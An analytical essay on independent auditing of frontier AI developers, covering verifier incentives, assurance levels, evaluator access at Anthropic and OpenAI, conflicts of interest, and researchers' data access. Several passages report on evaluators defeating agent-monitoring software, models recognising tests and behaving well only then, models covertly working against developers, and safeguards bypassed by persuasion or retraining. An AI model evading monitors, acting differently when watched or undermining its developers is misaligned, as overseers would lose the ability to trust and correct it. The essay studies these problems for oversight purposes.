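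Several proposals for AI would create a market much like the one for credit ratings. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, wants governments to set safety standards and license private "independent verification organisations" to check AI companies against them. A developer that chose to take part would pick its verifier, and certification would give it some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield, of Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, of Anthropic, have proposed something similar.

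Scholl thinks such a market would give people false confidence. The verifiers would compete for AI companies' business by being fast and cheap, and would demand no more than the government required. Some buyers of AI could be happy with a lenient verifier, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on others. People who buy a building, by contrast, usually want it to have passed a strict fire inspection, because they could be inside during a fire.

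Governments could make verifiers more independent by assigning them at random, so that companies could not shop around. But Scholl thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make verifiers develop better tests.

Licensing alone is a poor answer to this objection. The US government certified the credit rating agencies, and Gujarat's auditors made up readings even though the state licensed them, limited their terms and threatened to disqualify them. A licence deters cheating only if auditors who cheat are likely to be caught. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body modelled on the accounting board to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

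The Gujarat trial suggests that assigning auditors can be combined with some of the incentives of competition, though Scholl treats the two as alternatives. Under the new system, auditors could not compete for clients, but they could earn more by being accurate. A government could apply the same idea to AI by giving verifiers with better records a larger share of assignments, so that those with better tests would get more work. Duflo and colleagues also mention some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy charged higher prices even in Gujarat's ordinary market. This suggests that some clients will pay for quality, although reputation was clearly not enough to keep audits in that market honest.

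Rewarding accuracy requires some way of measuring it, and for AI this is the hardest part of the scheme to copy.

### Why AI is harder to check than pollution

Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors and engineers took samples at the same place with the same methods, typically about ten days apart, so a large gap between their readings was good evidence that something was wrong with the audit. AI evaluators have no common units or limits. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators score models differently, differ on what counts as a dangerous capability, and often don't state what would make a model fail. Slight differences in a model's version or settings can also change the result substantially.

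Suppose one evaluator found that OpenAI's Astra gave little help with biological weapons and another found that it gave a lot. The first might have been lenient, or the second might have been better at getting information out of the model. If pay depended on agreeing with a second opinion, as it did in Gujarat, the more skilful evaluator could lose money.

The problem is not the same for every claim.

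| Claim by an AI company | Could a second team repeat the check? |
|---|---|
| The public model refuses a fixed list of dangerous requests | Yes, if both teams use the same version and settings |
| The company monitored every training run | Yes, if the logs are complete |
| The model gives little help to someone making a biological weapon | Partly, because the result depends on the testers' skill |
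| The safeguards are good enough for release | No, because this is a judgement about attacks that nobody has tried |

Repeat checks like those in Gujarat could start with claims like the top two. They would be useful because the monitoring gap OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face break-in was of this kind. But the claims that matter most for catastrophic risk tend to be nearer the bottom, and evaluators might give those less attention if they were rewarded only for what the scheme could measure.

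A test of an AI model is also more informative when it finds a capability than when it doesn't. Evaluators who get a model to produce a working cyberattack have shown that it can, but evaluators who fail may not have tried the right approach. The most dangerous capability they find is therefore only a minimum for what the model could do. A commenter on Scholl's article adds that the rating agencies could at least read all the records of the loans they graded, whereas even a model's makers cannot interpret most of what goes on inside it.

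Advance warning can make both pollution audits and AI evaluations less reliable. Gujarat's factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so the engineers arrived unannounced. AI evaluators can test a public chatbot without telling the company, but they have to ask the company for access to an unreleased model. Unlike factory emissions, a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

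Random assignment would also work less well for frontier AI because there are so few auditors to assign. The trial had 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of specialist organisations evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and some of those cover a single type of risk. If just two are qualified to test for biological dangers, choosing between them at random adds little independence. Changing auditors often would also waste what they had learned about a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business. METR's team at OpenAI was still correcting early mistakes on its last visit, and a new team for each model would have to start over every time.

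The main finding is that the same audit firms reported more honestly when the companies they checked could no longer choose them or set their pay. This probably applies to AI too, because it does not depend on how pollution is measured, and there is no obvious reason why AI evaluators would be immune to such pressure.

An AI company can also influence evaluators without paying them. METR, for example, worried about future invitations. A central fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would stop a developer from withholding a fee, but the developer could still refuse to hand over a model or its records. Gujarat could in principle close a factory that did not submit an audit, yet around three in ten of the factories in the trial filed no report in a given year, some because they had shut down or claimed to be exempt. The researchers suspect that the dirtiest factories under the old system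 were especially likely not to file.

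## What happened when AI companies let evaluators in

Frontier developers mostly decide whom to let in, what to show them and how long they can stay, whereas Gujarat's regulator could order a factory to admit an auditor. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) presents outside assessment as a way to confirm safety claims and guard against blind spots, though at that time OpenAI mainly meant tests of its models. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to show outsiders some of their training records and let them question staff. These engagements are the best evidence so far on how much an outside check can add to what a company already knows.

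### Levels of assurance and terms of access

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance for an AI audit. They range from one where the auditor accepts most of the company's statements to one where the auditor assumes that the company might be trying to cheat.

| Assurance level | Time and access | What it can catch | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skill to bring out; anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
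| 2, moderate | Months; samples of training and test logs, incident records, interviews across departments | Negligence; favourable results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; every model, including its weights, and all relevant staff and decisions | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
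| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Level 1 was the highest level anyone had achieved when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. An auditor at that level might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor would also repeat some of the company's own tests, confirm that the company is selling the model it tested, and ask staff whether they follow the written rules. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced, which they thought would be practical by mid-2026.

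Levels 3 and 4 depend on tools that nobody has finished building. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor would need records of the company's computer use, protected by cryptography so the company could not alter them. The auditor would also need software that constantly monitors the company's models, and a much better understanding of what goes on inside them. Level 3 also requires several accredited auditors, paid by someone other than the company, with authority to examine whatever they like. Brundage and colleagues guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

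Their cost estimates are also very rough, but fees seem to be a small part of the cost of a check. In the invented example, one more safety test cost a company $50 million in delay, and a level 2 audit at $1 million would add only 2% to that cost. Whether the audit was worthwhile would depend far more on delay, leaks and false alarms than on its fee.

A company can grant deep access and still control the result, for instance by deciding what the evaluator publishes. The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, wrote a voluntary standard, AEF-1, to deal with such problems. Evaluators who adopt it complete a checklist about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. According to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), one of the standard's rules is that the company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Early adopters were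 METR, SecureBio and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour.

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) sets further conditions for evaluators who work inside a company. It says they should do no other significant business with the company and should have the same access as its senior risk staff. They should be free to publish, apart from limited redactions, and to speak directly to the board. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and should not punish any of them for an unflattering conclusion. More than 100 people signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Many signatories run evaluation organisations that would gain work from such a policy, although the ban on other business would also cost some evaluators money.

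### Four days with Astra

SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra, too few for assurance level 1 and far fewer than the 20 that AEF-1 says are often necessary, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power. An evaluator who refuses a short test may not get to test the model at all.

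A short test makes it even harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because an evaluator with little time will try the standard methods first and may never reach the unusual one that works. Using the AEF-1 checklist did not get SecureBio more time, but it did at least let the public know how little time SecureBio had.

### Checking the company's argument

Evaluators can also check a company's reasoning instead of running new tests. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. For the first review, METR read internal material, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees.

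In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work it was supposed to do. Anthropic sent a revised version before METR published its review, and METR reviewed that too.

The next review, in May, covered a different danger. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument about the risk of a catastrophe if Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automated AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than people could make them safe. Anthropic planned changes to its report, and METR updated its review to account for them. The reviews probably prompted some of these changes, although a better-argued report does not by itself make a model safer.

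Reviews like these can catch weak reasoning with few resources, but they start from the questions the company chose to answer. Readers may also have to rely on evidence they cannot see. In its updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's section relied heavily on non-public material, including internal tests and a staff survey, and that METR had not judged whether Anthropic was right to withhold it.

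Evaluators found more when companies invited them to attack something. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses. In a June progress report, METR (2026) said that the researcher had defeated some of the monitoring with modest effort, but that it would be very hard for models of the time to do so without being noticed. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee finished a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. These are the clearest cases of outsiders adding something, because they found flaws that the companies' own staff had missed. How much harm this prevents depends on how quickly the companies fix the flaws.

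METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was wider in scope and involved four companies. Over the years, METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have given it access to models. Assessing several developers together helps because outsiders otherwise learn most about whichever company has just had a public disaster. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor who sees several companies can spread good practices from one to another. But a developer that expects to compare badly can stay out of a voluntary assessment.

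### Eleven weeks on one question

In its most detailed study of Anthropic, METR examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It estimated that on well-defined tasks Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that number very uncertain.

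Nobody could have reached this estimate using released models alone. In its system card for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times. Using Anthropic's own index of test scores, METR arrived at 1.9 times and attributed the difference to newer models that Anthropic had not released. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

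METR was also sceptical of evidence of an even faster pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because the employees had put little thought into them and because making one person faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

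The study surprised METR's own team. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected substantial acceleration, although he had. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood, so the company still makes the official judgement.

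The public has to take much of METR's conclusion on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up, which would make the risks worse. That is a fair reason to withhold technical methods, but a company could use it to withhold almost any finding about why its models are improving. Anthropic did let METR tell readers how much was missing.

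The main result was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress while the study was under way. It may also have been welcome, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors like to hear that a product is improving quickly.

### Evaluators on the premises

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to those of its own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff can talk to the METR employees much as they would to colleagues, except about customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether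 it thought the redactions were justified.

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared this access to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot end the arrangement at will.

METR is so far the only organisation in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluator. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. Anthropic could therefore block an unfavourable SecureBio review of a Claude model, which matters when interpreting a favourable one.

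The October terms might not prevent redactions as heavy as those in the acceleration study, which McCandlish described as separate from the embedded work. Some of what Anthropic removed from that study may fall outside the agreed categories, but it is not always obvious whether something is a training method or a detail of model architecture. The first dispute over a redaction will reveal more about how well the agreement works than its wording does.

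Secrets could also leak through evaluators with deep access. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator with access to several frontier developers is an obvious target for spies.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. The team will check whether training rewarded models for covertly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards,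 and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours. But if an employee describes pressure from a manager that left no written record, OpenAI can keep the details out of the report by refusing to confirm them. Apollo may then disclose only that OpenAI refused and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

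| Engagement | Time | What the evaluators could examine | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's test of Astra at OpenAI | Four business days | A version of the model without its usual biological refusals | SecureBio published its own account of the conditions |
| METR's review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 sabotage report | About a month at most | The unredacted report and supporting material | METR published the review itself |
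| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 11 weeks | Internal data, results from unreleased models, staff interviews | Anthropic could remove non-public information |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Began in October 2026 | Most of what Anthropic's own risk teams can see | Anthropic has no veto but can redact agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | OpenAI can request redactions and decide whether to confirm staff statements |

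Several of these engagements now roughly match the time and access of assurance level 2, though each covers only part of a company's work. None reaches level 3, where the auditor could follow any lead without asking.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September. According to Mowshowitz, Altman pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators the same access as an employee. In its announcement, OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen to suit each assessment. It presents this as fulfilling a White House agreement and does not mention Altman's statement.

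That statement sounds less firm in other reports. NPR wrote that Altman was interested in such an arrangement, and ETV Bharat wrote that he supported the idea. OpenAI also calls these assessments a first phase, so it may widen access later. But the idea under discussion in all of these accounts was "employee-like" access, and an ordinary employee on a risk team would not need a new agreement to look at a second training run.

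### Who is independent enough

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, in mid-September, was the consulting firm Accenture rather than METR. NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access, but a month later only METR had reached the tier that provides it. Accenture also had a large commercial stake in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced a multi-year partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and help businesses adopt it. The partnership seems to break the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business, which was published days after the evaluation deal.

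When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic did not reply and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. Accenture may be too big to depend on a single partner, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that it had announced a similar deal with OpenAI days before. Having both deals makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but gives it a reason to avoid alarming customers about either. Arthur Andersen similarly both audited Enron and consulted for it. None of this shows that Accenture's evaluators have done poor work, but Anthropic could have avoided this conflict by choosing a firm that did not sell Claude.

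METR takes no fees from AI companies, but it has other ties to them. It uses their products for free, and it has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs.

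Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 lets evaluators overlook many such ties. On its checklist, evaluators say whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a competitor, but not whether anyone has just left or is about to join. METR could correctly answer "no" even though one member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the acceleration study. The AEF-1 checklist for the *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, did not mention that someone who worked on the report had recently left OpenAI. By comparison, the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

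Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's four assessors. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which suggests another way an evaluator's financial future can depend on the company it assesses.

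His criticism of the checklist is convincing, but his claim that the standard merely disguises "captured evaluations" goes too far. METR itself disclosed the job talks, and its study contradicted the impression given by Anthropic's public risk report, which an evaluator trying to please a future employer would be unlikely to do. A better rule would have removed the person in those talks from the study or kept them from shaping its conclusions. When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, they similarly let experts with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote.

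Strict conflict-of-interest rules would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, estimates that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. A ban on anyone who had worked at OpenAI in the past four years would exclude some of the people best able to spot what OpenAI had left out. It seems sensible to be strict about money and pending jobs, which an evaluator can avoid, and to rely more on disclosure for past employment.

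### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company also depend on its employees to speak openly with them. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he leaked its intellectual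 property, which he denies.

OpenAI disputes this. It said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

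These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither side has published evidence that would settle the matter. A sincere advocate of safety can still mishandle confidential information, and a company can enforce a genuine rule more harshly against people it finds troublesome. Mowshowitz says that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those outsiders had not seen OpenAI's evidence.

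The three feared that OpenAI would use the episode as an excuse to cut ties with METR. That had not happened by mid-November, when OpenAI signed its new agreement with METR. OpenAI also said it agreed with their recommendations on working with outside researchers. The three also feared that colleagues would become afraid to speak, which is much harder to assess because an employee who decides not to mention something to an evaluator leaves no record of it.

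In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators, but it does not ask for equivalent protection for the employees who talk to them. With written rules about what staff may share, employees would know what was safe to discuss, and a company that dismissed someone for a real breach could cite the rule.

### What honest evaluators cannot establish

Evaluation also has scientific problems that better terms would not solve. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, thinks researchers do not yet know how to evaluate even the simplest forms of AI effectively. Results become less reliable as tests expand from a single model to a product, and then to many agents working together. The Hugging Face break-in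 involved hundreds of agents, so tests of a single agent might not have predicted it.

Models that recognise tests create a further problem. Evaluators can test whether a model would deceive its users by putting it in a realistic situation and watching what it does. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well for that reason alone. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in a statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the chance to see how models act when they think nobody is watching.

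In the earlier invented example, a clean report from a checker who caught 60% of false safety claims could raise confidence in a claim from 90% to about 96%. If dangerous models recognised half of the tests that would have caught them, and passed by behaving well, the checker would catch only 30% of false claims, and a clean report would justify about 93% confidence. If they recognised every such test, confidence should stay at 90%, even though the report could look exactly the same as in the other two cases.

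Evaluators are trying several ways around this problem. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to work against their developers during ordinary internal use, when they have less reason to suspect a test. But records of that use can show only what the company's monitoring picked up, and outsiders have found weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo will also assess whether people could detect such intentions in a model's written reasoning. OpenAI has admitted that this reasoning is less informative in Astra than in its predecessor. Goodfire examines the model's internal activity. This method does not rely on the model behaving naturally, but researchers can still interpret only part of what they find.

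Evaluation has still produced some knowledge. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a very long-term goal, which would be much more worrying than cheating to get a better score. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, considers evaluation results among the best evidence available on whether models are safe, but says it is hard to tell at any given time whether that evidence is sufficient.

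Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies update their models, change the software around them and give them new tools. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and to withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would need to know about the change, and at present they usually have to wait for the company to tell them.

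## What independent researchers can study without a company's invitation

Academics, journalists and civil-society groups can retest a released model at any time, even if its developer hasn't announced a change. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI rely on public products and published information. No contract limits how long these researchers can work or lets the company cut passages from their findings. But they see much less than an embedded evaluator does, and the company can usually close their accounts.

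### What an account or a download allows

With an account, a researcher can ask a chatbot questions, set tasks for an agent and count how often it does something it shouldn't. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many flaws that outsiders found in models after release. Some researchers got past safeguards using persuasion or languages that are rare in training data. Others removed the safeguards by retraining a model through the developer's paid service, in ways that were hard to detect. An account is also enough to check results like Bowen and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o complied with half of a set of dangerous chemistry requests.

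Some developers publish their models' weights. Researchers can download these open-weight models, inspect their internal activity and repeat the same test years later, all without an account that the developer could suspend. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing used either Meta's Llama models, largely for these reasons, or OpenAI's models, which were capable and widely used. However, a flaw in Llama may not exist in ChatGPT, which has different training and safeguards.

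With a closed model, even a refusal can be hard to interpret. The model may have declined, a separate filter may have blocked the question, or the app may have cut off the answer. Developers also update and withdraw models. If two researchers get different results a month apart, they may not know whether one of them made a mistake or the company changed something.

Researchers also lack data on how people use the products, and this matters most when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. If *r* is the failure rate and *n* the number of test conversations, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. A researcher who runs 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A company that handles ten million conversations a day would have about 1,000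 examples in each day's logs. Researchers can improve their odds by guessing which topics cause trouble, but the company can look for those topics in its logs.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors lose by not seeing inside a model. They simulated three audits using a small program as the auditor. They varied how many of the model's answers the program received, how large the program was and how much of the model's internal activity it could read.

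One audit measured how differently a model treated two groups of people by estimating the gap between its average predictions for each group. Across 1,650 small models, seeing more of the model's answers and using a larger auditing program helped more than seeing its internals. In another audit, the developer sometimes substituted the model's response to a different input, as a company might do to look fairer than it is. Access to the internals helped most in that case. To detect lies by four open-weight language models, the auditor needed to read one layer of internal activity, while more data and a larger program helped modestly.

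A newspaper could therefore usefully study whether a hiring tool favours men with little more than a user account, but it would struggle to show that the company had rigged the tool's answers. These results come from controlled simulations, two of them on tiny models, and the auditing programs learned from examples with known right answers, which outsiders rarely have. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise where a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not.

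*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) concludes that evaluators of dangerous capabilities can offer only basic assurance when they are limited to prompting a model and have little time and information. Uninvited researchers are in an even weaker position because they normally get the model with its safeguards on.

### Terms of service, lawsuits and cost

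Longpre and colleagues reviewed developers' terms of service in 2024 and found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited much of this research. The terms banned attempts to get around safeguards, which is reasonable for criminals but also applies to a professor testing whether the safeguards work. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot judge how common the suspensions were or whether they were justified.

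The paper describes one case, involving the artist Reid Southen, who is also one of its authors. Southen investigated what he and Gary Marcus called Midjourney's "visual plagiarism problem", and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. The company also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to replace an account, and the lost subscriptions could add up to hundreds of dollars.

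Besides losing money, academics who are banned can have their other projects disrupted if those need the same account. Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers chose milder topics to avoid trouble, or shared their findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who had gone ahead with such work, so it leaves out anyone who gave up beforehand and could understate the problem.

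Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who bypass technical protections on copyrighted work. It is unclear whether either law applies to tricking a chatbot, but few graduate students would want to risk a lawsuit. When The New York Times sued OpenAI, the company asked the court to dismiss the case, alleging that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking.

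Independent researchers are also short of computing power and colleagues. In an opinion piece, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is privately owned and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She argues that academics who depend on companies for computing power end up asking different questions. But universities can rent privately owned computers, and the auditing programs that Goyal and colleagues trained were small enough for a laptop. The shortage of computing power matters much more for running large open-weight models or testing agents on tasks that take days. The shortage of people may be harder to fix, because a university with a grant for computers still can't match the salaries that AI companies pay.

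### How social media companies shut researchers out

Researchers who study social media met these problems years earlier. New York University's Ad Observatory investigated political advertising on Facebook through a browser extension that volunteers installed to share information about the ads they saw. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the project and its operators. Clark (2021) wrote on Facebook's behalf, in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*, that the project had collected data by unauthorised means and that the company had acted to protect privacy in line with an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

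The FTC contradicted this within days. In *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, Levine (2021) told Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. He added that Facebook had since acknowledged its mistake. Bradbury reports in *FTC scolds Facebook for citing it in researcher ban* that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had reviewed the extension's code twice and was satisfied that it respected users' privacy. Facebook may have sincerely objected to any tool that copied data from its site, but it was also enforcing its own rules against people who were studying its advertising business.

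Companies can also end access without accusing anyone. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year. Researchers who depended on either tool had no right to keep it, however carefully they had behaved. In August 2026 Meta agreed, subject to a court's approval, to new protections for American teenagers. Boutopoulou (2026) explains in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that without data from Meta, outsiders will find it hard to establish whether those protections work.

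Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a right to access data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. It offers two routes to this data, which Bruns (2026) describes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, notes on a talk by the researcher Katrin Weller.

| | Public data | Non-public data |
|---|---|---|
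| Examples | Posts that anyone can see | Records of how a service profiles users or tests new features |
| Who decides on applications | The company | A national regulator, usually Ireland's |
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Independent researchers, with or without an institution | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Results so far | Acceptance varies widely by company; the Commission has fined X | 49 applications by 19 May 2026, none approved by mid-September |

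X shows how a company can resist giving researchers data even when the law requires it. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) draws on the European Commission's decision. For five months after the public-data rule took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024, the only month whose figure is not redacted, it accepted 4.7%. X named only three employees who worked on applications, all part-time. It often asked applicants for more information on one point, then rejected them on another. Yet anyone who paid X $5,000 a month could get equivalent data, which makes it hard to believe that privacy was the main obstacle.

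The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for its treatment of researchers. Researchers have also gone to court. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) recount in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International lost an earlier case about German elections because it had waited too long to sue. In February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give it access to its data, with no limit on quantity, until the end of June to study the Hungarian elections. The ruling also confirmed that researchers can sue in their own country. But a right that researchers must sue to enforce is of limited use to small groups without lawyers, especially when an election is weeks away.

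In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promises to let eligible researchers collect public data automatically, provide a free interface and process applications faster. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, suspects that X mainly wanted to avoid daily penalties, and notes that an appeal could still change its obligations. CrowdTangle and Twitter's free interface were both voluntary, contrary to his claim that no platform has ever volunteered this kind of access, but their closure supports his point that researchers cannot rely on goodwill.

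The company's attitude still matters under the DSA. According to Bruns, researchers' reports to a tracking project suggest that X rejected about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three-quarters. The researchers who reported their results may not be typical, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

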